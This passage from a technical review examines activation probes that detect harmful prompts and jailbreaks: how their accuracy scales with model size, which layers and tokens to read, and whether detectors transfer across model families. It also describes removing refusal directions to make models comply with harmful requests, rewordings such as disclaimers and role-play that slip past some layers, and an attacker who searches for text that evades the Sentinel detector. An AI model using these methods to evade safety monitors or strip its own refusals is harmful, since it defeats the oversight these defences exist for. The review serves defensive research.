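With g = 0.42 and B = 53, the longer version of the law gives 0.10 at 7B, which matches the measurement. It also cuts the typical error on general harm from 0.040 to 0.012. The paper's main text keeps the simpler law for the all-layer probe because the extra constant makes little difference on most datasets, but a team planning a detector for harmful requests should use the longer version.

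The square root is also an approximation. It comes from the truth dataset on Qwen2.5, where the best exponent was 0.51. On the other five datasets, the best exponent ranged from 0.12 to 0.40, so extra size saved fewer labels there than the law implies. However, using the best exponent in each case barely improved predictions for models left out of the fit.

The measured curves show the size effect without any formula. This table gives the number of labels each Qwen2.5 model needed to reach a given error. A dash means a million labels were not enough.

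| Model size | General harm, error 0.10 | General harm, error 0.05 | Jailbreak, error 0.20 | Jailbreak, error 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 560,000 | – | 430,000 | – |
| 1.5B | 7,100 | – | 12,000 | – |
| 3B | 1,400 | 28,000 | 3,800 | – |
| 7B | 920 | 19,000 | 5,000 | – |
| 14B | 460 | 5,500 | 2,800 | 96,000 |
| 32B | 350 | 2,300 | 1,300 | 29,000 |
| 72B | 120 | 790 | 540 | 20,000 |

On the 72B model, reaching an error of 0.10 took 120 labels for plain requests and 20,000 for requests inside jailbreaks. No model smaller than 14B reached that error on jailbreaks. Larger models don't always need fewer labels, though. The 7B model needed more than the 3B model to reach an error of 0.20 on jailbreaks.

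### Predicting the next model

A team that has fitted the laws to a family's smaller models can estimate how well a probe will work on a larger one before training the probe. Wu and Wei tested this on Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, using at least three model sizes to predict the probe's error on the next. With the largest number of labels, 72% of predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05.

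Models of similar size have similar errors, so a fair baseline for the law is to assume that the next model will have the same error as the largest one already measured. This guess came within 25% of the true error in 49% of cases, compared with 72% for the law. The law's advantage was greater over a larger jump in model size. When fitted to the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models, it predicted the errors of the 32B and 72B models to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for the guess.

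Predictions were less accurate for smaller numbers of labels. Across whole curves, starting at 32 labels, only 47% of the predictions for the next size were within 0.02. This matters because many teams will have hundreds or thousands of labels for a new model rather than a million.

The laws can also help a team decide whether to collect more labels or use a larger model. Suppose a team has data for Qwen2.5 models up to 7B, with 10,000 labels each, and wants to reduce the error on truth to 0.13. The laws predict that the 7B model would need 14,900 labels and the 14B model 7,230. The computation needed to process the training examples, estimated by multiplying labels by parameters, is then slightly lower for the 14B model, and measurements confirmed that it needed less. Over 45 such decisions, the laws identified the option needing less computation 73% of the time, compared with 58% for a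 simple rule of moving to a larger model once the current one stops improving. This comparison leaves out the price of labels and the cost of serving a larger model, either of which could reverse the decision.

### Which kind of probe to use

The last-token probe does better than the all-layer probe when there are few labels, but worse when there are many. On truth with Qwen2.5-32B, laws fitted to the smaller models predicted that the two would perform equally well at 9,300 labels, and the measured figure was 9,100. With 32 labels on the 72B model, the last-token probe's AUROC was 0.28 higher.

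The all-layer probe has a larger advantage over the simpler probe on small models. With a million labels, its lead in AUROC on truth was 0.08 at 0.5B and less than 0.005 at 32B and 72B. A team with a large model and a modest number of labels may lose little by using the simpler probe.

Wu and Wei tested this kind of choice on 200 random combinations of model and label count across all six datasets. Choosing by the laws gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of cases, compared with 68% for a fixed rule of switching to the all-layer probe at 10,000 labels.

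### What the scaling study leaves open

The main results cover only dense base models, whereas a deployed defence is used on a model that has had further training and may not be dense. Wu and Wei also probed some chat and mixture-of-experts models, but only for truth and only with the last-token probe.

Their main results are also AUROCs, not detection rates at a low false-positive rate. As a rough guide, if harmful and harmless requests both produced bell-shaped scores with the same spread, a probe with the 7B model's fitted jailbreak AUROC would catch about 27% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 1%, and one with the 72B model's would catch about 40%. Real scores may not have this shape, but the calculation shows that a probe can improve steadily with model size and still miss most harmful requests. Wu and Wei found that their formulas, with new constants, fit the miss rate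 at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1% about as well as they fit the probe error. This suggests that detection under strict thresholds also improves predictably with size.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their probes against an attacker who tries to evade them, but Wu and Wei did not. They used a fixed set of jailbreaks, and their training and test sets contain different requests but share the same jailbreak templates and encodings. Claude also wrote the general-harm requests in both sets. Wu and Wei's study therefore does not show whether probes work better on larger models when the prompts come from an unfamiliar source.

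### Does size also change the shape of the signal?

Larger models could also represent harm in a more complicated way. If so, a linear probe might miss part of the signal, and a small neural network should do better. Wu and Wei tested this for truth by replacing the last-token probe's linear classifier with networks of three sizes. AUROC fell by 0.001 to 0.004, averaged over 13 base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3 families, so a linear classifier seems to be enough, at least for truth.

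Refusal is different, because several directions can control it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) examined this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, using seven chat models, including four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 1.5B to 14B. They started with a random direction, rather than averaging hidden states as Arditi and colleagues had, and adjusted it in small steps by gradient descent until it met three goals. Removing the direction should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

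They then looked for sets of directions that all work. They optimised several directions at right angles to one another, b₁ to bₙ, so that any mixture of them with non-negative weights would also control refusal:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where every λ is at least 0

The mixtures form an n-dimensional cone. To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from it, removed each one in turn and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested.

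Within Qwen2.5, the larger models appeared to support cones with more dimensions. At every size, more of the sampled directions failed as the cone gained dimensions, but this happened faster in the smaller models. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that this may be because larger models have wider hidden states, which leave more room for separate directions. Hidden states have 5,120 numbers in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model.

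However, some of this difference may come from how easy it is to remove each model's refusal in general. Removing the single direction found by averaging gave an attack success rate of 53% on the 1.5B model and 76% on the 14B model. A cone in the smaller model therefore starts from a lower success rate, even with one dimension. The size difference also appears mostly when removing refusal. When Wollschläger and colleagues added directions to cause refusal, most directions worked at every size, even in cones with many dimensions.

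There is some other evidence that width matters. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) compares probes on ordinary 7B chat models with probes on versions with lower-dimensional internal representations. The probes were less accurate at separating harmful from harmless prompts on the reduced versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-1.1-7B. This tests width more directly than comparing models of different sizes does, although altering a model in this way could also damage the signal for other reasons.

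Training can change the shape of the refusal signal even when model size stays the same. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 chat model. When the refusals in the training data all begin similarly, training pushes the model's activations in a few similar directions, and removing those directions easily disables refusal. Fine-tuning on refusals with varied openings could spread the changes over more directions and make refusal harder to remove. The result comes from one small model, but it suggests that comparisons between sizes could mislead. If a developer trains its larger models on more varied refusals, those models may have more refusal directions for that reason alone.

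The number of refusal directions also depends on what researchers count. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports 11 because it computes one direction for each category of test prompt, so a different number of categories would have given a different count. Wollschläger and colleagues count directions that can each control refusal alone. They found that removing one direction can weaken another in later layers, even when the two are at right angles. When they looked for directions that could be removed without affecting the others, they still found several that controlled refusal, but each new one was less effective.

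Another way to count is by how many directions an attacker has to remove. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) tests this on Qwen3 models by removing one, three or five directions. On Qwen3-8B, removing one direction left the attack success rate below 50%, while removing three raised it above 50%. The paper did not test removing two, so the minimum could be two or three. Larger models do not always need more, since Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal with a single direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

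All of these counts are about refusal. A defence that adds or removes a refusal direction may need several directions on some models, and the right number has to be found by testing each model. For a probe that detects harmfulness, there is much stronger evidence that the signal is clearer in larger models than any evidence that its shape changes with size.

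## Which layers carry the signal, and do they change from model to model?

Most layers of a transformer carry some signal that a request is harmful, and the best layer for a probe is often between the middle of the network and about 85% of the way through. The best layer depends on the model, what the defence measures and which prompts researchers use. A team that switches models should therefore choose the layer again, although small mistakes in the choice seem to matter little.

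In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (2026), Liu, He and colleagues fitted a separate probe to every layer of six chat models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, ranging from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They then combined a few layers of each model into one detector, called Sentinel. For Qwen2.5-72B, the paper reports only Sentinel's overhead and that accuracy stayed above 0.9, so its evidence about layers is limited to models with at most 8 billion parameters.

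### A probe at every layer

Each of these probes is a small neural network with 100 units between its input and output, rather than a linear classifier. Its input is the hidden state of the last prompt token.

On Qwen3-4B, the probe did poorly on the embeddings, the numbers the model looks up for each token before its first layer. After just one layer, the probe separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well, and its performance became steadier in deeper layers.

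The sudden jump occurs because the last token's numbers depend on that token alone until attention in the first layer brings in information from the rest of the prompt. Just after that layer, the numbers still reflect little more than which words the prompt contains. If a probe already works well there, vocabulary is probably enough to separate the two classes.

The training data makes this likely. The harmful class was 1,000 descriptions of sexual images, and the harmless class was 1,000 sentences about home life that an OpenAI model wrote to convey warmth, comfort or happiness. Liu and colleagues describe the classes as structurally matched, and one pair they print shares a setting. But neither class consists of requests, so the training data included no harmless questions about dangerous subjects. Comparing layers on this data mostly shows where a model represents sexual content, which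 may not be where it represents the harm in a request.

### Rewordings that some layers miss

In the more useful part of the study, Liu and colleagues tested the probes on 16 rewordings of harmful prompts. Some put a disclaimer before or after the prompt, for example that the content is fictional or artistic. Others add a role-play, a change of subject or a cheerful phrase. For each layer, they measured the share of reworded prompts that the probe still scored above 0.5.

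Every rewording lowered detection at some layers, but the affected layers varied between rewordings. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, detection at early layers still caught most prompts that began with a disclaimer, while detection at deeper layers missed many of them. Disclaimers at the end of the prompt mainly lowered detection at the middle layers. The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B.

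Liu and colleagues also report that role-plays and similar rewordings cut the models' refusals by 41% but the performance of mid-layer probes by only 6%. They conclude that the models often detect a harmful prompt in their middle layers but then fail to refuse it.

Their evidence for where this failure happens is weaker. On Qwen2.5-7B, they compared the hidden states of each original prompt and its reworded version. For role-plays and similar changes, the cosine similarity stayed fairly steady through the middle layers, then dropped below 0.6 after layer 25. They interpret this as the point where the model overrides its refusal. However, the last layers prepare the next token, and a role-play may call for a different next token whether or not the request is harmful. Testing harmless prompts with the same rewordings would show how much of the drop is related to refusal.

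### Choosing layers that fail on different prompts

If different layers miss different rewordings, a detector that reads several layers should miss fewer. Liu and colleagues choose the layers with a greedy algorithm, which adds one layer at a time and never removes one.

The algorithm first discards every layer whose probe has an AUROC below a set minimum and ranks the rest. It then describes each remaining layer by a list of its detection rates, one for each rewording. It selects the best layer first, then works down the ranking, adding a layer only if its list has a low enough cosine similarity to the list of every layer already chosen. Finally, it joins the hidden states of the chosen layers into one vector and trains a single classifier on it.

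Suppose there are only two rewordings. Layer A catches 90% of the first and 30% of the second, layer B catches 88% and 32%, and layer C catches 30% and 90%. The similarity between A and B is almost 1, so B adds little once A is in the set. The similarity between A and C is 0.6. With a limit of 0.95, the algorithm would keep A and C.

These are the layers it chose, with Sentinel's average accuracy over four test sets:

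| Model | Number of layers | Chosen layers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 1, 3, 6, 10, 12, 19, 21 | 0.933 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 1, 3, 6, 8, 14, 20 | 0.905 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 3, 4, 9, 12, 19, 24, 31 | 0.914 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 1, 4, 7, 12, 16, 21, 28, 32 | 0.937 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 20 | 0.928 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1, 6, 9, 11, 20 | 0.937 |

The sets of chosen layers differ even between models with the same number of layers, so a team can't copy the layer numbers from one model to another. Liu and colleagues say in their summary that harmful and harmless prompts are strongly separable at roughly 50–70% of a model's depth, yet 27 of the 38 chosen layers are in the first half of their respective models. The algorithm selects for variety, so it doesn't necessarily favour the most separable layers. But the early layers did pass the minimum AUROC,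 which again suggests that word choice is enough to separate harmful from harmless prompts in this training data.

The exact set of layers may not matter much. When Liu and colleagues replaced the best set with a slightly worse one, accuracy fell from 0.932 to 0.903. They call this drop minor, and it does suggest that neighbouring layers carry similar information, but it means about 40% more errors.

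### What the accuracy figures measure

Three of the four test sets (SneakyPrompt, I2P and MMA) contain prompts for image generators, many of them sexual, so they resemble the harmful training examples. Sentinel's accuracy on these sets was between 0.88 and 0.995, with no false positives.

The fourth set, called Labelled, mixes tweets, harmful instructions and synthetic text. Sentinel's accuracy was about 0.84 on every model. The published precision and recall imply that about 84% of the texts are harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would be equally accurate. They also imply that Sentinel flagged more than 90% of the harmless texts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would have caught only 5% to 26% of the harmful texts.

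Sentinel flagged 91% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 72% for JBShield, the two-direction defence described earlier. But a high catch rate means little for a detector that also flags most harmless text from an unfamiliar source. However, Sentinel was 97% accurate on a mix of harmless and adversarial multi-turn conversations, which is some evidence that it doesn't flag everything unfamiliar.

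Sentinel's accuracy on Qwen2.5 also seems to conflict with the size law, since it was higher on the 1.5B model (0.933) than on the 7B model (0.905). About four-fifths of that gap comes from I2P, where Sentinel caught 94% of harmful prompts on the smaller model and 76% on the larger one. In the other two families, Sentinel did slightly better on the larger model.

Easy data explains part of this, because it leaves a larger model little room to improve. But that would make the two models equal, so it doesn't explain why the smaller one is ahead.

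The threshold may explain the rest, since the size law is about AUROC, not accuracy. On Qwen3-4B, Sentinel had an AUROC of 1.000 on SneakyPrompt, yet it missed 17% of the harmful prompts because they scored below the threshold. The same may have happened with Qwen2.5-7B on I2P. It's impossible to tell from the published AUROCs, because those for the Qwen2.5 models match the values that yes-or-no decisions would give instead of scores. So this study is not good evidence against the size law.

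### An attacker who knows the detector

Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows which layers the detector reads and can search automatically for added text that lowers its score. The attack succeeded every time against a detector that reads one layer, after an average of 13 search steps, but in at most 58% of cases within 500 steps against the full Sentinel.

Reading several layers helped because an attacker had to lower the signal at all of them, and changes that lowered it in early layers often raised it in deeper ones. But an informed attacker could still evade the detector more than half the time, so it is weak on its own.

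The paper nevertheless says that its defence makes such attacks effectively infeasible. That claim follows a second test, in which every attack failed, but the attacker also had to keep the hidden states close to those of a prompt that the model refuses. This requirement makes the attack harder, and a real attacker could ignore it and use the first method.

### Does the same relative depth work in every model?

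A common shortcut when moving a probe to a new model is to read at the same relative depth. If layer 16 worked in a model with 32 layers, a team would try layer 24 in a model with 48. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) places probes this way, at 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% of a model's depth.

Data from Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, provides a test. The study is mainly about reusing probes after further training, but it first had to choose a layer in each of four base models. Tsatsos divided the 450 XSTest prompts into eight groups that share alarming words, then chose the best layer eight times, leaving out a different group each time. Counting the first layer as 1, the choices were:

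| Base model | Number of layers | Median choice | Relative depth | Range of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 19 | 68% | 64–71% in seven cases, 100% in one |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 18 | 56% | 41–75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 41 | 85% | 58–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 44 | 69% | 69% in six cases, 47% and 75% in the others |

The shortcut works for some pairs of models but not others. The 7B model's 68% depth corresponds to layer 43 in the 32B model, next to the median choice, but to layer 33 in the 14B model, eight layers too early. The 14B and 32B models belong to the same family, so models within a family don't always match.

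Part of the spread between models is probably noise. The models' medians span 29 percentage points, but the layers chosen for the 14B model alone span 38, even though any two of those choices were based on mostly the same prompts. This would happen if many layers perform almost equally well, because small changes in the data would then determine which one is chosen. Four models are too few to tell how much of the remaining difference is real.

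If many layers perform almost equally well, choosing the wrong one matters less. Tsatsos repeated the main experiment with each model's median layer fixed, and the effect of moving a probe to a successor hardly changed. This suggests that relative depth is a reasonable place to start looking, as long as the team then tests the layers around it. The check doesn't show what happens eight layers away.

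### Other signals peak at other depths

The best depth also depends on what a defence measures. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, studied how uncertain a model is about the next token as it reads through a prompt. They took hidden states from eight evenly spaced layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B, and applied each model's final output step to them early. This technique, known as the logit lens, gives a probability p for every possible next token. The uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities:

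H = −Σ p · log p

Entropy is 0 if the model gives one token all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Nikolenko and colleagues computed entropy at every token and measured whether it tended to rise or fall along the prompt. One of their measures, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of positions and counts how often the later one has the higher entropy.

This trend separated harmful from harmless prompts best at about 69% of the depth, averaged over the three models. Layers from roughly 50% to 85% of the depth were useful, and the best layer varied by model. The 69% figure is approximate because only eight layers were tested, and the nearest others were about 14 percentage points away.

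The models differed more at the last layer. This table gives the average AUROC of Kendall's τ over six pairs of datasets:

| Model | Trend on harmful prompts | At about 69% depth | At the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Entropy falls | 0.798 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3-8B | Entropy falls | 0.752 | 0.743 |
| Gemma-7B | Entropy rises | 0.796 | 0.458 |

A detector that reads only the last layer would lose almost none of the signal on Qwen and all of it on Gemma. A team also has to check the direction of the trend for each model. If it moved the detector from Llama to Gemma and still treated falling entropy as a sign of a harmful request, the AUROC would be 0.20 instead of 0.80.

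However, this signal may have little to do with harm. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and the main harmless ones from two general collections. When Nikolenko and colleagues instead used JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful ones, the average AUROCs for another measure of the trend fell from 0.76–0.94 to 0.35–0.44, which is worse than guessing. They conclude that the trend reflects how a prompt is built, not whether it is harmful. The result about depth therefore shows where these models respond to a prompt's form, and a harmfulness probe may work best at other depths.

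In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared layers in nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to decide which layers their defence should monitor in each model. Their signal is attention entropy, which is low when a token draws on a few earlier tokens and high when it draws on many. At each layer, they measured how well this signal separated AdvBench and HarmBench prompts from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

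In each model, a continuous range of layers did well, mainly in the early to middle part of the network. The depth of this range varied between models, and Dang and colleagues recommend choosing the layer separately for each one. Models from the same family tended to peak at similar depths, which fits Wu and Wei's finding that the best layer was nearly the same in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tsatsos's two larger Qwen2.5 models are a partial exception.

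The best AUROCs in this comparison were close to 1, but harmful requests and maths problems differ in almost every way, so a layer that separates them may be detecting numbers or the style of a word problem rather than harm. With closely matched prompts, the best range of layers might be different, perhaps later, because recognising the purpose of a request probably takes more processing than recognising its subject.

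There is little evidence for larger models. Hoffend (2025), a student researcher, measured how far apart the hidden states of related prompts were in each of Llama-3.1-70B's 80 layers. The difference was largest around layers 74 to 77 for plain harmful prompts, but for jailbreaks it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by about half before the output.

This could mean that a layer chosen on plain requests is too late for jailbreaks, but the experiment can't show it. In one of the published jailbreak examples, both prompts ask how to break into a car and only one begins with a fake system instruction, so the difference between them reflects that instruction. Hoffend also didn't test harmless prompts with jailbreak formatting, and lists doing so as the most important next step.

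### Which token to read

Designers of a defence also have to choose which token positions to read, and researchers have tested this choice less thoroughly than the choice of layer. Most of the probes described so far read the last token of the request or of the whole prompt. Alternatives include averaging over several tokens, or scoring every token and taking the highest score, as Wu and Wei's all-layer probe does.

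Liu and colleagues compared using the last token with averaging over the whole prompt. On SneakyPrompt, averaging gave an accuracy of 0.332, about 0.6 lower than using the last token. They argue that averaging dilutes a signal concentrated near the end of the prompt.

An accuracy of 0.332 is too low for dilution alone to explain. Harmless prompts make up at least half of this test set, so a detector that called everything harmless would score at least 0.5. The result suggests that the averaged scores fell on the wrong side of the threshold, or were even in the wrong order. A new threshold might have recovered much of the loss, so this single test doesn't rule out averaging.

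Averaging over fewer tokens can work. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens and got AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest, where the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. He didn't try other lengths, so it's unclear whether eight tokens work better than one.

Reading only the last token has a weakness, because that token's hidden state depends heavily on where text is added. Liu and colleagues put nearly the same disclaimers either before or after the prompt and measured how far each one moved the last token's hidden state, using 1 minus the cosine similarity to the original, averaged over all layers. On both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a disclaimer moved it by about 0.09 when placed before the prompt and about 0.47 when placed after.

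Much of that difference probably has nothing to do with safety. A disclaimer at the end changes which token comes last, so the probe reads a word from a different sentence. When users write the prompt, they can change what the probe reads just by adding a sentence. Averaging over more tokens, or scoring each one, should make a detector less sensitive to this, but the studies here don't test that directly.

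Positions in the user's text are easier to carry over to a new model than positions in the chat template, which may change with the model. Tsatsos left out the template, so each base model and its successors received the same tokens. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means the chat models ran outside the format they were trained for.

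## Do different model families carry the signal in the same way?

Probes can detect a harmfulness signal in every major open-weight family that researchers have tested, and several families arrange prompts in similar ways in activation space. A detector built on some families can work on another, but only after a translation step, and usually less accurately. Jailbreaks weaken the signal much more in some models than in others.

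If a probe trained on Llama detects harm in Llama and another trained on Gemma detects it in Gemma, harm is decodable in both families, but the two models may represent it quite differently. To find out, researchers have to compare the models' geometry, meaning how each one positions the same prompts relative to one another. Even if the geometries are broadly alike, a detector trained on Llama may fail on Gemma, so researchers also have to test it there directly.

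There is already strong evidence that probes can detect harmful requests in several model families. Llorente-Saguer fitted probes to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Wu and Wei also covered OLMo and Ministral, and the error again fell as model size increased, though faster in some families than in others. But both studies tested each probe only on the model it was trained on, so they can't show whether the families represent harm in the same way.

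### Comparing models with unrelated coordinates

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares the weights of probes that read the responses of Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-4 models. For every pair of models, the cosine similarity between the weights was within 0.02 of zero.

Two model families could represent harm similarly and still have a cosine similarity near zero, because the same coordinate can play a different part in each model. The paper found a similarity close to that of two random vectors with 4,096 entries, which is typically within about 0.016 of zero. This shows that a team can't copy weights from one family to another, but it doesn't show whether the families hold the same information in different forms.

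A fairer comparison uses the relations between prompts, which don't depend on each model's coordinates. *Skin-Deep* (2026) uses centred kernel alignment, which in effect tabulates how similar each pair of prompts is inside each of two models, then compares the two tables. Every pair of models in the paper's core families was more alike than the same pair with its prompts shuffled (p < 0.001).

Comparison with shuffled prompts is a weak test, because two models that both group prompts by topic would pass it. The signal also peaked at different depths in different models. For some pairs of models, where one model's layers separated the prompts well, the other's layers at the same relative depth tended to separate them poorly.

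### A detector for a family it has never seen

The most direct test of reuse comes from Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*. They ran the same 300 ordinary prompts, called anchors, through one model from each of five families. They then described every new prompt by its similarity to the anchors instead of by its raw hidden state:

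coordinate i = cosine similarity of (h − μ) and (aᵢ − μ)

Here h is the new prompt's hidden state, aᵢ is the hidden state of anchor i in the same model, and μ is the average hidden state over all the anchors. A prompt is then represented by 300 numbers in every model, whatever the model's width.

The earlier toy example shows why this helps. A harmful request was at (1.5, 0.5) in model A and at (0.5, 1.5) in model B, which swaps the two coordinates. Suppose two anchors are at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in model A, and so at (0, 1) and (1, 0) in model B. Leaving out μ for simplicity, the request's similarities to the two anchors are 0.95 and 0.32 in both models. A probe that uses these similarities therefore gets the same input from either model.

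Kim and Han computed directions for ten concepts, including sentiment, toxicity and mathematics, and compared them in these shared coordinates. Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. Between Gemma and the other four, the average was 0.19.

They then trained a detector on four families and tested it on the fifth. They call the relevant concept refusal, but they trained the detector to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so it is really a harm detector. This table gives its AUROC on each family left out of training:

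| Model left out | WildJailbreak (plain requests) | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

A harm detector can work on an unfamiliar model family, though less reliably on Gemma. Scores for Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi were within 0.01 of one another on XSTest but differed by up to 0.20 on JailbreakBench, where the harmless requests closely resemble the harmful ones.

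Kim and Han partly attribute the lower JailbreakBench scores to borderline harmless requests, such as one for a story whose main character uses heroin. These requests may explain why the scores fell overall, but they don't explain why Phi did so much better than Mistral, because all five models received the same prompts.

Despite the datasets' names, none of these tests used jailbreaks. For each model, Kim and Han also picked the layer where its directions best matched those of the other families, which may have improved the results slightly. Picking the layer this way requires labelled prompts even for the model that is supposed to be new. The similarity was fairly stable across the middle layers, so this advantage was probably small.

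### Learning a map between two models

Another approach is to learn a map that predicts one model's hidden state from another's. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They ran 12,800 neutral pieces of text from Wikipedia through each model and recorded the last token's hidden state at a layer about 44% of the way through. This gave them pairs of hidden states, one from each model for the same text. They then fitted a matrix M and a vector b so that, for models A and B:

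h_B ≈ M · h_A + b

The matrix M, which predicts model B's hidden state from model A's, was fitted with ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large entries in M. M has one row for each number in model B's hidden state and one column for each number in model A's, so the hidden states can differ in width. The fitting needs no labels. If a probe transferred through M works on the new model, it does so because the two models' representations of the concept correspond in roughly the same way as their representations of ordinary text.

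To reuse model A's probe on model B, a team needs the map in the other direction, from B to A, which Sadeghi and Becker fitted separately. The team could translate each of B's hidden states into A's coordinates and apply the old weights w. It is simpler to translate the weights once:

w · (M · h_B + b) = (Mᵀw) · h_B + w · b

Mᵀw is the new set of weights, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. In the toy example, M swaps the two coordinates, so A's weights (2, −1) become (−1, 2), the weights that worked on model B. The last term, w · b, adds the same constant to every score. This doesn't affect AUROC, but it can change which requests score above a fixed threshold.

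Transferring a steering direction, which an intervention adds to the hidden states, requires the map from A to B instead. Suppose B stores one of A's numbers at twice the size. Changing that number by 1 in A then corresponds to changing it by 2 in B, whereas a probe weight of 2 in A has to become 1 in B to give the same score.

Sadeghi and Becker carried probes and steering directions for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, both ways between each pair of models, 12 cases in all. The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. The carried steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own directions, and in 11 of the 12 cases they kept a smaller share than the probe did.

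The probe figures are less impressive when expressed as errors (1 minus AUROC). The target models' own probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Keeping 81% to 91% of the part above 0.5 reduces an AUROC of 0.97 to between 0.88 and 0.93, which raises the error from 0.03 to between 0.07 and 0.12.

Some of the loss may come from the map rather than from a difference between the models. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the hidden states on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Fitting the map on text more like the prompts it will translate might help. For a harm detector, that could mean including requests as well as encyclopedia sentences.

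For both concepts and in all three models, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered the model best. Steering with the best truthfulness probes had only 21% to 64% as much effect as steering with the difference between the two class averages. A defence that both detects and intervenes, as JBShield does, may therefore need a different direction for each.

These results are about truthfulness and sentiment, so they don't show how much accuracy a harm probe would lose. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tested probes for a different concept, the importance of a step in a model's reasoning. Those probes also lost accuracy when moved to another model, but they lost less between DeepSeek models than between families.

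Gemma was not an outlier in Sadeghi and Becker's study, where every carried probe kept at least 81%, so its poor results with anchors may come partly from the anchor method. The average variance of a number in the hidden state was about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. If a few very large numbers account for most of Gemma's variance, they would dominate a cosine similarity, whereas a fitted map can learn to give them less weight. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies used different versions of Gemma and mostly different concepts.

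### Maps within a family

Most earlier maps connected models from the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred probes between two small Pythia models and steering vectors between two sizes of Gemma 2. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used a similar map to steer larger models with vectors from smaller ones.

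Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to safety in *PRISM* by looking for directions linked to unsafe tool calls, which are harmful requests that a model sends to outside software. They fitted their maps on harmless inputs only, and report that the directions transferred to larger models of the same family, including from Llama-3.1-8B to the 70B version.

Bonás and colleagues still needed some labelled data for each larger model to choose the layer and the strength of the intervention. The chosen layer was deeper in the large Llama than in the small one (99% of the depth, up from 84%), but shallower in the larger Ministral (53%, down from 65%). Even within a family, then, a map doesn't remove the need to search for a layer.

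Maps can also link many layers at once, so a team doesn't have to match layers one to one. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) reports that this beat all the alternatives by a wide margin on three datasets. Pairing layers at the same relative depth was the next best method.

### Two kinds of refusal in three families

Families can also share a pattern without anyone translating between them. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of unsafe requests with refusals where the model doesn't know the answer. They used chat models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a version of each they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

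Their dataset has 213 sets of four prompts on a shared topic. In each set, one prompt is unsafe, another asks about something that doesn't exist or that the model can't know, and the other two are closely matched versions of these that the model should answer. For each kind of refusal, they computed a direction from the answerable prompts to the refused ones. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models.

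In every model, probes transferred better from safety refusals to unanswerable questions than in the reverse direction. Probes trained on safety refusals were 80% to 86% accurate at separating unanswerable questions from answerable ones, while probes trained on unanswerable questions were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety.

In all three families, then, a detector that reads a refusal signal may also flag harmless questions that the model can't answer. A developer would need to include such questions among the harmless examples when measuring the false-positive rate.

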